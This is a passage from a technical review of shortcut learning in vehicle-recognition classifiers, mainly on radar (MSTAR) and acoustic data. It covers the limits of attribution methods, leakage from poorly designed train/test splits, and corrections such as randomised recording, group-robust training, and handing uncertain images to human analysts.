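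The map is also coarse. In the original paper's networks, a standard photograph 224 pixels wide gets a grid of 14 by 14 cells, each 16 pixels wide. A radar image 128 pixels wide would get only 8 by 8 cells from the same network, so a cell at the edge of a vehicle would also cover some of the ground beside it.

Heiligers and Huizing concluded from Grad-CAM maps in 2018 that a network relied on clutter for six of the ten MSTAR classes. According to Shaya, that network classified 97.6 percent of the images correctly. Heiligers and Huizing also reported 97.2 percent accuracy with only the vehicle visible and 77.0 percent with only its shadow, presumably after training on such images. The vehicle therefore contained almost all the information the network needed, even for the classes where the maps highlighted the ground.

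*Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP* (2022), by other researchers using the same method and data, reaches the opposite conclusion, that a network trained on MSTAR used only the target and "the clutter plays no role in it". Both results could be right, because networks that score equally well can depend on different cues. But the conclusions might also differ because the maps came from different layers, or because people judged the maps differently.

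*A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) adds a third possibility, that Grad-CAM does not work well on radar images. With a ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's maps were too spread out to follow the vehicle's outline and sometimes fell on the background. The paper attributes this to the way radar forms images and proposes a method whose maps stay on the vehicle. But a map that highlights the grass may be accurate if the network uses the grass. A method that always highlighted the vehicle would also produce maps that stay on it, and would hide any reliance on the background. Maps that match a person's expectations are good evidence only if other evidence has already established what the network uses.

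### Dividing a score between regions

Li, Yang and colleagues, whose study of MSTAR's signal-to-clutter ratios came up earlier, wanted a number for each region instead of a heat map. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are regions of the image, and the winnings are the network's score for the correct class. Let v(S) be the score when only the regions in S are visible. The share of region i, out of a set N of regions, is

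$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is how much the score increases when region i is added to S. The fraction in front makes the sum an average over every order in which the regions could be uncovered.

In an invented example, an image has two regions, the target and the clutter. It scores 6 with only the target uncovered, 4 with only the clutter uncovered, 7 with both uncovered, and 0 with both covered. Uncovering the target adds 6 if it comes first and 7 − 4 = 3 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 4.5. Uncovering the clutter adds 4 if it comes first and 7 − 6 = 1 if it comes second, so its share is 2.5. The shares add up to 7, the score for the whole image.

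The two regions overlap in this example. Their separate scores add up to 10, but their combined score is only 7. The difference of −3 is their interaction, which the shares of 4.5 and 2.5 don't show.

Real interactions can be much larger and in the opposite direction. When Belloni and colleagues blacked out parts of the test images, their network recognised the 2S1 self-propelled gun in 3 percent of images with only the vehicle visible, 8 percent with only the clutter visible, and 97 percent with both visible. If an all-black image counts as an error, applying the Shapley formula to these accuracies and those that involve the shadow gives about 47 points to the vehicle, 50 to the clutter and none to the shadow. Neither the vehicle nor the clutter was much use without the other, but these shares make it look as if each contributes half of the accuracy on its own.

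### Clutter's share in eight networks

Li and colleagues divided each MSTAR image into target, shadow and clutter, and computed a Shapley value for each region for eight networks. The table gives each region's share of the total.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clutter | Target | Shadow | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 0.3 | 36% | 45% | 20% | 95.7% |
| AM-CNN | 2.6 | 27% | 53% | 20% | 97.2% |
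| EfficientNet-B0 | 4.0 | 31% | 41% | 28% | 92.8% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 6.5 | 33% | 38% | 29% | 93.1% |
| MVGGNet | 16.8 | 34% | 33% | 33% | 95.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 21.3 | 39% | 35% | 26% | 95.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.5 | 38% | 36% | 26% | 98.0% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 27.8 | 50% | 27% | 23% | 98.2% |

Clutter's share ranges from 27 to 50 percent across the eight networks. The network with the largest share also has the highest test accuracy, so choosing by test score would mean picking the one that depends most on the ground. In the two most accurate networks, clutter counts for more than the vehicle.

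In all eight networks, target and clutter together contributed more than the sum of their separate contributions. Li and colleagues also followed A-ConvNet during training and found that clutter's share rose early, which fits the earlier evidence that networks tend to learn simple cues first. For the four classes with the lowest signal-to-clutter ratios, the target's contribution to A-ConvNet's score was negative, meaning that covering the vehicle raised the score for the correct class on average.

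To find out whether networks use this ratio of vehicle to ground brightness as a cue, Li and colleagues drew a new ratio for every image at random from between 11 and 14 decibels. They then multiplied the clutter pixels by

$$\alpha = 10^{(\text{SCR}-\text{SCR}')/20}$$

where SCR is the old ratio and SCR′ the new one. If an image has a ratio of 9.5 decibels and draws 12.5, α is 0.71, so the ground becomes 29 percent darker while the vehicle stays the same. Afterwards the ratio no longer indicates the class, but the pattern of light and dark within the grass is intact.

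Clutter's share fell, so the ratio was one of the cues. It remained considerable in the larger networks, and Li and colleagues conclude that these networks had memorised the texture of the ground. Shaya's background-only networks did well even after a correction for brightness, which supports the same conclusion.

The link with size is less certain than the link with texture, because the eight networks also differ in design and only MVGGNet and the three larger ones started from weights learned on photographs. But this pretraining probably doesn't explain the link, since it reduced ConvNeXt-Tiny's reliance on clutter and raised its test accuracy from 55 to 98 percent.

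### What replaces a missing region

A network cannot receive an image with a hole in it, so removing the clutter always means replacing it with something else. This replacement is called the baseline, and the contribution attributed to the clutter depends on it. Suppose the clutter adds 0.1 to the score for each unit of its brightness, independently of everything else, and its brightness is 40. For the same network and image, the clutter's contribution is 4 against a black baseline, zero against another meadow of brightness 40, and −2 against a brighter meadow of 60.

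None of these answers is wrong, since each comes from comparing the image with a different alternative. Li and colleagues used faint random noise instead of plain black; black would hardly have changed the dark shadows. But noise is also unfamiliar to a network, so some of clutter's share may reflect the network's response to an unfamiliar image. The failures on the self-propelled gun may also partly reflect this response.

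### Maps that resemble the picture

Some attribution methods give nearly the same map whatever the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for this. One replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the maps before and after. The other trains a second network on randomly shuffled labels, which it can only memorise, and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A method that explains what a network has learned should give clearly different maps in both tests.

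Grad-CAM and the plain gradient passed the test because their maps changed when the network's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation, which sends only positive gradients back through the network, produced almost the same maps with random weights, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training.

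Two other methods gave mixed results. One multiplies each pixel by its gradient. The other, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline image to the actual image and multiplies the sum by the difference between the two images. With random weights, the signs of the scores became meaningless, but the outline of a bird was still visible in the maps because of the multiplication. In a radar image, a bright pixel with a value of 200 and a gradient of 0.01 gets a score of 2, while a shadow pixel with a value of 5 and a gradient of 0.1 gets only 0.5. The vehicle will therefore tend to stand out against its shadow even if the network is more sensitive to the shadow.

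This weakens a common argument about what networks learn. *High-resolution and reliable automatic target recognition based on photonic ISAR imaging system* (2022) applied Integrated Gradients and two related methods to a network for radar images. The highlighted pixels followed the targets' contours, and the paper concludes that the network tells targets apart by their shape and structure. The network may well do so, but the maps alone are poor evidence because an untrained network could produce similar contours.

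*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) criticizes these tests, showing that their results depend on the task and the data. If a picture contains only one object, a map is likely to highlight it both before and after training. The paper therefore used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object in these pictures and passed. A failure in the original test may thus reflect the pictures as well as the method. A pass is also limited evidence, since it shows that a map depends on the weights but not that it describes their effect correctly.

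### One attribution, two behaviours

The invented case with two regions shows a deeper limit of Shapley values. Imagine a second network in which the target alone scores 4.5, the clutter alone 2.5 and both together 7. Its Shapley values are 4.5 and 2.5, as before. Suppose the highest score among the other classes is always 5. Without the clutter, the original network scores 6 and still recognises the vehicle, but the second scores 4.5 and does not. Nobody could predict this difference from the Shapley values, because they are the same for both networks.

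*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this is a general problem for methods with two properties. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Both properties sound desirable, and Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, have them.

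The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how a network responds to small changes in a feature, for example whether it responds at all. The user sees only the attributions and has to decide between two possibilities. Specificity is the user's success rate when the first possibility is true, and sensitivity is the success rate when the second is true, each for the least favourable network. For networks flexible enough to bend their output away from the image in question, the theorem states that

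$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

A coin toss achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so in the worst case the attributions are no better than guessing.

Completeness requires attributions to add up to the difference in score between the image and a baseline, which may be far from the image. Under one rule, the score might rise by 0.1 for each unit of clutter brightness. Under another, it might rise to 4 by a brightness of 20 and then stay flat. With a black baseline and a clutter brightness of 40, the clutter gets an attribution of 4 under both rules. But if the ground darkens to 30, the score falls by 1 under the first rule and stays the same under the second. An engineer therefore can't use the attribution to predict whether wet grass would lower the score.

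A worst case may be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight standard data sets. They trained ten networks on each with different random seeds, then varied one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range to see how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing at identifying the features that mattered. Simpler methods such as the plain gradient could do better on tables of numbers, but on images all the methods were close to guessing.

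The image experiments treated single pixels as features, so they provide little evidence about regions as large as the clutter in an MSTAR image. But the theorem extends to groups of features, and it applies to the Shapley values that Li and colleagues computed because those values are complete and linear. Their result is therefore best read as a comparison of whole images with dark noise, not as a prediction of what would happen on other grass. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the network many times on inputs altered to test it. Computing Shapley values for three regions already requires running the network on all eight combinations of visible regions, and those eight scores contain more information than the three averages made from them.

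### Looking at the features themselves

Attributions show where a cue is, but not what it is. If a heat map highlights a patch of grass, the classifier could be responding to the grass's brightness, its texture or a single reflecting stone. Cui, Yang and colleagues add in *Explainability of Deep Networks for SAR Target Recognition via Class Activation Mapping* that such maps are static and do not show how the important regions move when the input changes.

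Belloni and colleagues instead examined the network's filters, the parts of a convolutional layer that each detect one pattern. For each test image, they listed the 20 filters in each layer that responded most strongly. They then measured how much these lists differed between vehicle types and between random groups of images. On MSTAR, the difference between vehicle types was about 5 times the difference between random groups in the early layers and 15 times in the deepest. On the group's own images of scale models, the ratio rose from 2 to 6.

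The filters also became more specific to the direction a vehicle was facing, although neither the labels nor the loss included direction. Separating views apparently helped the network distinguish vehicles, much as it did for the silhouette trees. These results show when a filter responds, but not which pattern triggers it. A filter that responds only to one type of carrier could be detecting the carrier's hull or the grass it was parked on.

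More recent work has improved the maps of where internal features respond. The 2025 paper on self-matching explanations also includes maps from the early layers of a ResNet-50, which preserve more detail, and reports that these maps stayed on the vehicle. *Manifold-based Shapley for SAR Recognization Network Explanation* (2024) finds that networks trained on MSTAR also use shadows and spots of interference. It compares methods partly by having people rate explanations from 1 to 10, so it has the same problem that a convincing map may not be correct.

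### Rules designed to be readable

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that trying to explain an unreadable model after training is a mistake, because it perpetuates bad practice and could cause catastrophic harm. Rudin says people should instead build models that are readable from the start when decisions are important, and gives examples from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision.

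The disagreements over MSTAR support part of this argument, since years of heat maps have not settled what the networks use. The vibration sensor that matched a weigh-in-motion station illustrates the alternative, because an engineer can check every step of its axle rule. The rule uses a few named inputs, so it avoids most of the difficulties caused by correlated features, nameless features and interacting numbers.

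A readable rule, however, can use only the patterns that people have thought of. An axle table cannot separate a bus from a truck with the same axle spacing, but the Irvine network usually could. Selvaraju and colleagues describe this kind of trade-off between accuracy and readability as typical. On the silhouettes, even the best decision tree made many more errors than the quadratic discriminant, though this is one small data set and better features might have closed the gap.

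Some networks are designed to avoid the choice. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image network designed to show people how much each patch of the picture contributes. Its maps of these contributions change greatly when its weights are randomized, so they pass the test that guided backpropagation failed. This makes the location of a cue easier to trust, but people still have to work out what in the patch the network responded to.

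Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, questions how much the users of military systems need explanations. Many autonomous weapons follow simple targeting rules with no AI, so they are not opaque. For systems that are opaque, Wood considers explanations useful mainly to designers and to people investigating faults. Soldiers need to predict when a system will work, and they can learn this by training with it, as they do with animals in combat roles. An explanation could also do harm by making a system seem safer than it is.

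Soldiers who train with a system learn how it behaves under training conditions. A network that recognises vehicles by the ground around them would be predictable as long as exercises took place on familiar ground, and soldiers would have no reason to expect trouble elsewhere. To warn them, the designers would need to know which cue the network relies on.

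## Testing what the rule depends on, and correcting it

Designers can find out which cue a network relies on by changing its input and seeing how the output changes. They will have fewer misleading cues to find if they keep artifacts out of the data, which depends mostly on how they plan the recording.

### Recording in random order

Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, learned this from a project on recognising insects. In his account, which *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes, his team had 54 classes of insects in vials of alcohol. Student workers photographed them one class at a time, because the vials were stored in boxes sorted by class. The bubbles in the alcohol looked different from day to day, so they indicated the class. The classifier was surprisingly accurate, but a heat map suggested that it was "reading the bubble patterns and ignoring the specimens".

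A heat map alone is weak evidence, and photographs of vials without insects would have made a stronger test. Still, the order of the work explains how the bubbles could have revealed the class. Dietterich advises always randomising, even without knowing what one is controlling for. If the students had taken vials from all the boxes in random order, each day's bubbles would have appeared with many kinds of insect and would no longer have helped to predict the class. The same precaution would have dealt with a change in the lighting or a dirty lens.

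A radar team can rotate vehicles among parking spots so that the spot doesn't identify the vehicle type. Suppose ten vehicles of different types stand on ten spots. If none of them moves, the spot identifies the type every time. If they all switch spots halfway through the recording time, each spot holds two types, and the best guess from the spot alone is right 50 percent of the time. With four equal rounds on different spots, this falls to 25 percent, and with ten it reaches the chance level of 10 percent. Every round should include all ten vehicles, so that the day doesn't identify the type either. Rain between rounds can still reveal the type, because only one vehicle may have stood on a given spot while the grass was wet, so the team should keep some whole rounds out of the training set and use them for testing.

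A laboratory offers more control. For *Investigating sanitized and controlled image dataset to train deep convolutional neural networks* (2022), Pichler, Hueber and Hennequin photographed miniature military vehicles indoors and added counter-examples and altered copies of the images. They report that networks trained on these images could detect and classify real vehicles outdoors. This shows that the approach is feasible, but not that it works as well as training on real vehicles.

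### One drive-past, many clips

A careless split between training and test data can make results look better than they are, even when the recording was well planned. Suppose a microphone records 100 vehicles, each driving past once, and someone cuts every recording into ten clips. A random split puts 700 of the 1,000 clips in the training set and 300 in the test set. The chance that all nine other clips from a test clip's drive-past are also in the test set is about 0.3⁹, or 2 in 100,000, so practically every test clip has near-copies in the training set.

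A rule might give each test clip the label of the most similar training clip. If 90 percent of test clips match a clip from the same drive-past, all of those labels are correct. If the rest match clips of other vehicles and 60 percent of those labels are correct, the rule's accuracy is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 96 percent. But clips of a vehicle that is not in the training data can only match clips of other vehicles, so the rule's accuracy on new vehicles is 60 percent.

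Putting 70 vehicles in the training set and the other 30 in the test set would reveal this. It would also show how small the test is. If the clips of one vehicle tend to be all right or all wrong, 300 clips give little more information than 30 independent examples, and the standard error is about 9 percentage points rather than 3.

In *UniqueShip*, Hashemi, Stout and colleagues (2026) measured how the split between training and test sets affects results on underwater recordings of ships. They trained the same network (Swin, a transformer for images) on pictures of the sound, once with the recordings split at random and once with all recordings of each ship in the same set. They made this comparison for two ways of turning sound into a picture.

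| Collection | Classes | Random split | Split by ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepShip | 4 | 69–71% | 58–59% |
| VTUAD | 5 | 82–89% | 35–42% |
| UniqueShip | 5 | 78–83% | 62–67% |

The gap is probably largest for VTUAD because its random split separates one-second pieces of sound, whereas DeepShip's separates longer files. The version of VTUAD in this test also has just 93 ships, only five of them tankers, so a classifier could learn little about tankers in general.

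A random split can also make the wrong network look better. On UniqueShip, ViT, another transformer, scored higher than Swin with the random split (84 against 83 percent on the better type of picture) but lower with the split by ship (65 against 67). Both differences are small, and the second is within the variation between repetitions.

Hashemi and colleagues propose grouping recordings by ship, grouping background recordings by day, and publishing the split. They also found that doubling the number of ships while keeping the hours constant raised accuracy by about 2.5 points, compared with about 1 point for doubling the hours with the same ships.

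Developers of driving software describe the same mistake. In interviews for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026), one engineer recalled pooling images from several cars and randomly splitting them 70/30. Others had found images of the same scene on both sides of a split, and advised keeping each driving sequence on one side. Separating sequences may not be enough if the cars return to the same streets. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reviews a study of two well-known driving datasets used for mapping, in which performance dropped significantly when the training and test areas did not overlap.

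Test accuracy also depends on which site is used. *Hearing What You Cannot See* (2020) trained a classifier on microphone recordings to detect vehicles approaching from behind corners. When the training and test recordings came from different locations, accuracy ranged from 53 to 79 percent and was generally lower than when both came from the same location. For one pair of locations, accuracy was 66 percent, but 79 percent when the training and test locations were swapped, so accuracy at one new site may not predict accuracy at the next. It is better to leave each site out of training in turn and test on it.

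The right split depends on how people will use the classifier. A permanent station on one road will record new vehicles on new days but never a new site, so a split by vehicle and day is enough. A radar on an aircraft will record new vehicles, days and sites. Holding out several things at once leaves many recordings unused. If ten vehicles each visit five sites, there are 50 recordings. A test on two new vehicles at one new site leaves 32 recordings for training and two for testing, and the other 16 belong in neither set because they share a vehicle or a site with the test recordings. A collection with one vehicle per class, such as the Turing Institute's silhouettes, cannot be split by vehicle.

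If nobody knows how a dataset was split, *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) suggests leaking 10 and then 20 percent of the data on purpose. This raised an object detector's scores by more than 12 percent at each step when the split was clean, but never by more than 5 percent when it already leaked. The test would wrongly indicate leakage for a network that scores 96 percent on a clean split, because its score can rise by only about 4 percent.

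### A procedure for testing

With a sound split in place, engineers can test what the rule depends on. For radar images or photographs, the steps are as follows.

1. Work out the chance level from the shares of the classes in the test set, and compare every later score with it.
2. Blank out the vehicle in both the training and test images, and train a new network on them. A score well above chance means that the surroundings contain information about the class. It doesn't mean that the original network uses this information. A score near chance means only that this kind of network could not extract any.
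3. If the vehicles are off-centre, train another network on the position of the blank area alone. A score above chance means that part of the result in step 2 may come from the position.
4. Go back to the original network, trained on whole images, and swap the backgrounds of its test images. If accuracy falls by more than the pasting itself can explain, the network uses the background.
5. Change one condition at a time, such as the site, the day, the viewing angle or the sensor, and keep the amount of training data constant. The fall in accuracy is the cost of that change. It does not identify the cue that failed.
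6. Repeat the tests with several random seeds, because networks with equal scores can rely on different cues.

Step 4 needs its own control because pasting leaves visible edges, which alone can disturb a network. Suppose a network correctly classifies 95 percent of the original images, 92 percent when their backgrounds are replaced with ones from other images of the same class, and 60 percent when the backgrounds come from other classes. Pasting then accounts for about 3 points of the loss, and the misleading backgrounds for about 32.

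In step 5, changing everything at once, as the US Air Force did in its missile trial, would not show what to fix.

Engineers should also measure accuracy separately for each group, meaning each combination of a class and a value of the suspected artifact. In the truck depot example, 1,000 training photographs would include 475 trucks on gravel, 475 cars on asphalt, 25 trucks on asphalt and 25 cars on gravel. The rule based on the ground gets every photograph right in the two large groups and every one wrong in the two small groups, so its average accuracy is 95 percent but its accuracy on the worst group is zero. The rule that uses only body height is 90 percent accurate in every group.

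Shaya estimates that the background-only and target-only controls require only two extra training runs per setting, and recommends that every paper on radar recognition report them along with the size of the blanked area.

### Taking the ground out of radar images

Once tests have exposed a shortcut, the most direct correction is to remove the ground from the images and train on the vehicle alone. This raised the accuracy of Shaya's networks in new scenes by 8 points, but they were still wrong in more than two-thirds of cases. A person or program must also locate the vehicle in every new image. Dong and colleagues object that cutting out vehicles is complicated and risks losing some of their details. A tight outline would also remove the vehicle's shadow.

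Another approach keeps the ground but varies it while the label stays the same, so the ground no longer helps to predict the label. In 2023, Geng and colleagues trained networks on vehicles pasted into other clutter, according to Shaya.

In the truck depot example, if every vehicle is pasted onto gravel and asphalt equally often, the ground indicates the correct vehicle type only half the time. Its log-odds therefore fall from 2.94 to zero, and the classifier relies only on body height. Accuracy rises from 50 to 90 percent at new sites but falls from 95 to 90 percent at the old ones, because the ground was a useful cue there.

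A successful correction can lower the score on the ordinary test. Pasting also has a drawback in radar images, because replacing the clutter removes the vehicle's multipath echoes.

*Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment*, by Peng and colleagues, goes a step further than relying on the labels. The general idea of aligning features is to give the network the same vehicle x on two different grounds, as x and x′, and add a penalty if its internal features h differ:

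$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert^2$$

The first term is the usual loss, and λ weights the second. If λ is too small, the penalty can have little effect on training. If λ is too large, training can reduce the penalty by making the features the same for every image, which would make them useless for recognition.

Dong and colleagues avoid cutting and pasting altogether. In their method, a second network computes a weight for each of the first network's internal features. Multiplying the features by these weights is supposed to strengthen those that come from the vehicle and weaken those that come from the background. They call this a causal regulariser, and the total loss is

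$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{ce}} + \lambda \sum_t L_{\text{cr}}^{t}$$

where the first term is the cross-entropy with the original features and the second is the cross-entropy with the reweighted ones.

On the standard MSTAR test, the method raised the accuracy of the VGG16 network from 92.8 to 98.6 percent, ResNet-18 from 95.7 to 98.2, and A-ConvNet from 98.4 to 99.2. Dong and colleagues take this as evidence that their method removes the effect of the background, but there are reasons to doubt it. Both terms of the loss measure only agreement with the labels and contain no information about where the vehicle is, so if the grass predicts the label, a large weight on the grass also reduces the loss. Since the standard test has much the same ground as the training set, a network could gain accuracy there by using the grass better. The corrected networks also have a second VGG16 attached,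 so part of the gain may come from their larger size.

A harder test in the same paper kept one T-72 tank for training and used five others for testing. Accuracy with VGG16 rose from 90.9 to 94.0 percent overall, but only from 79.7 to 80.2 percent for one of the tanks. This is better evidence that the method helps with unfamiliar vehicles. However, the test images all showed T-72s, so a network that labeled too many vehicles as T-72s would also have scored well. None of these tests replaced the background clutter in the images.

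It remains unclear which of these corrections works best in unfamiliar surroundings. Shaya lists three candidates: darkening the background in steps, pasting vehicles onto other backgrounds, and penalising attention outside the vehicle. Shaya leaves the comparison to later work.

### Training for the worst group

Other corrections come from general research on image recognition and work with any artifact that someone can label. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

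$$\min_\phi\; \max_g\; R_g(f_\phi)$$

Here R_g is the average loss of the rule on group g. In practice, the procedure gives each group a weight and raises the weight of groups with high losses, so they have more influence on the next step. At the truck depot, the 25 trucks on asphalt and the 25 cars on gravel would soon dominate training, and a rule based on the ground would no longer have a low weighted loss.

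A large network can also reduce these losses by memorising the 50 photographs. It would then do well on every training group but still fail on new photographs of trucks on asphalt. Sagawa and colleagues, who developed the usual version of the method, therefore combine it with a strong penalty on large weights and stop training early.

Deep feature reweighting, also known as last-layer retraining, takes less computation than retraining the whole network. Kirichenko and colleagues take a network that already relies on an artifact, freeze every layer except the last, and retrain that layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from every group. This works if the network has learned to extract the real cue but gives it too little weight. If training on the artifact kept the network from learning the real cue at all, retraining the last layer can't correct the rule. Experiments by Shah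 and colleagues, in which networks ignored every complex feature, suggest that this could happen.

A third method, Just Train Twice, trains one network, then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. At the depot, these would be the 50 vehicles on the "wrong" ground. But if 20 of the other 950 photographs have wrong labels, the first network's correct answers on those will also count as errors, and 20 of the 70 examples with extra weight, or 29 percent, will have wrong labels.

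These methods date from around 2020 to 2023, and more recent comparisons have found mixed results. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested Group DRO and last-layer retraining against three methods that use explanations of the network's decisions. They deliberately made the conditions hard. Most of their data sets had 800 training and 200 validation images, and the small groups, in which the artifact contradicted the class, had only 8 training and 2 validation images.

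With groups this small, a balanced set for retraining the last layer contains only 32 images, 8 from each of four groups. The settings are also hard to choose, because accuracy on two validation images can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent. Delzer and Bender conclude that tuning becomes unreliable in such conditions.

The methods based on explanations generally did better, and counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent. In this method, software changes an image just enough to change the network's answer, for example from "truck" to "car". If it did so by turning gravel into asphalt, an expert will say the image still shows a truck, and the altered image goes into the training set with that label. The process then repeats. This adds images to small groups, such as trucks on asphalt, and works even if a group is empty.

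Bender also helped develop the winning method, so independent tests would be valuable. The images showed faces, tissue samples, ovarian follicles and coloured squares, and each task had only two classes. Delzer and Bender acknowledge that the method takes a lot of work with many classes, and with 40 types of vehicle there are 1,560 possible changes from one type to another. To treat all methods alike, they applied Group DRO to networks that had already learned the shortcut. This may have put Group DRO at a disadvantage, because researchers normally use it from the start. They note that earlier independent comparisons sometimes found that ordinary training did as well as any correction.

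*BiasFlow* (2026) points out that last-layer retraining leaves the earlier layers unchanged, and that high worst-group accuracy doesn't prove that those layers ignore the artifact. Further training on biased data might therefore bring the shortcut back. *$A^2$* (2026) makes a related case for removing the artifact from the input before the network processes it, as Shaya did by blanking out the ground.

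### Artifacts that nobody has named

Most of these corrections work only if someone has already identified the artifact. Dietterich's team would not have labelled photographs by their bubbles until it suspected that the classifier was using them. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) adds that a small group may not capture the full variety of the examples it stands for, and that having several artifacts makes the groups smaller still. Two classes and one yes-or-no artifact give four groups, and three such artifacts give 16. Forty types of vehicle in five scenes would give 200, some of them empty.

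Some methods try to discover the groups. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes several that infer the groups and then train the classifier to improve on the group where it performs worst. Spectral relevance analysis computes a heat map for every image and sorts the maps into clusters, so that a person can look at a few clusters instead of thousands of maps. Delzer and Bender found that it struggled when the features were complex or the groups very unequal, which is when it would be most useful. It also has the same faults as the heat maps it relies on.

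The better measures work without anyone having to identify the shortcut first. Recording in random order protects against both bubbles and dirty lenses, and testing at a new site can reveal a shortcut before anyone knows what it is. Blanking out the surroundings removes every artifact in them, including those nobody has noticed.

Blanking, however, also removes any useful information outside the vehicle. More generally, people who insist on cues they recognise may throw away real patterns. The Irvine network could distinguish many buses from trucks by the shape of a magnetic signal, a cue few people would have approved in advance. An expert checking altered images might also reject a real pattern because it means nothing to them.

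Removing a cue from inside a network can damage other cues. One group of methods in Delzer and Bender's comparison finds the direction in the network's feature space that corresponds to the artifact and removes that component. Suppose the first of two features measures the vehicle's height and the second measures the gravel. If the method finds the direction (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1), the features of a tall vehicle without gravel change from (1, 0) to (0.64, −0.48). The height signal falls by 36 percent, and a false gravel signal appears. This mistake is likely if most tall vehicles in the data stand on gravel, which is why these methods compute the direction from images of a single class.

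Sometimes it's unclear whether a cue is an artifact. Doctors' ink marks can mislead a skin-cancer classifier, but *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* points out that they also reflect a doctor's concern. A classifier that uses them may be more accurate in clinics where doctors mark moles the same way. The essay suggests testing this with a trial in various hospitals.

The same approach addresses the worry about vehicles. Engineers can judge a cue by whether it keeps predicting the class when the place, day and equipment change, regardless of whether a person would use it. If they train on many sites and choose between rules by their accuracy at sites left out of training, they can keep a rule that uses an unfamiliar pattern from the vehicle and reject one that relies on a patch of grass. This only works if the sites vary enough. If every site has trucks on gravel and cars on asphalt, a rule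 that identifies trucks by the gravel will still be accurate at the sites left out.

### Passing the image to a person

Even a corrected rule will be applied in conditions far from its training data, where it may be better not to use its answer. Shaya suggests a simple check for radar images, since the radar's downward viewing angle is always known. For each type of vehicle the image might show, a program computes the gap between this angle and the nearest angle in the library. If the gap is large, the image goes to an analyst. Unlike the missile detector's confidence, the angle does not depend on the network's output.

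Shaya did not test this rule, but the accuracy figures for different angles give an estimate of its effect. A network trained at 30 degrees correctly classified 71 percent of images at 45 degrees and 30 percent at 60 degrees. If it receives equal numbers of both, its overall accuracy is 50.5 percent. If an analyst takes all the images at 60 degrees, the network's accuracy on the rest is 71 percent, but the analyst has to look at half of the images.

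The rule has to check every type that could be present, not only the type the network names. In the experiment with the incomplete library, networks assigned most images of missing vehicles at 60 degrees to types with training images at that angle. The gap is zero for those answers, so a program that checked only the network's answer would accept them all. Checking all 40 types would flag these images, but it would also send the analyst all the other images at 60 degrees, including those the network gets right. Information about which vehicles operate in the area could shorten the list of types to check.

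Engineers could extend the check to the place and season if the image comes with a location and a date. The check can't detect changes that nobody records, such as a tarpaulin over a truck's load. It helps only if the analyst does better than the network on the images in question. For radar images, the analyst needs training, and perhaps a photograph of the same place, because untrained people cannot tell vehicles apart in them.
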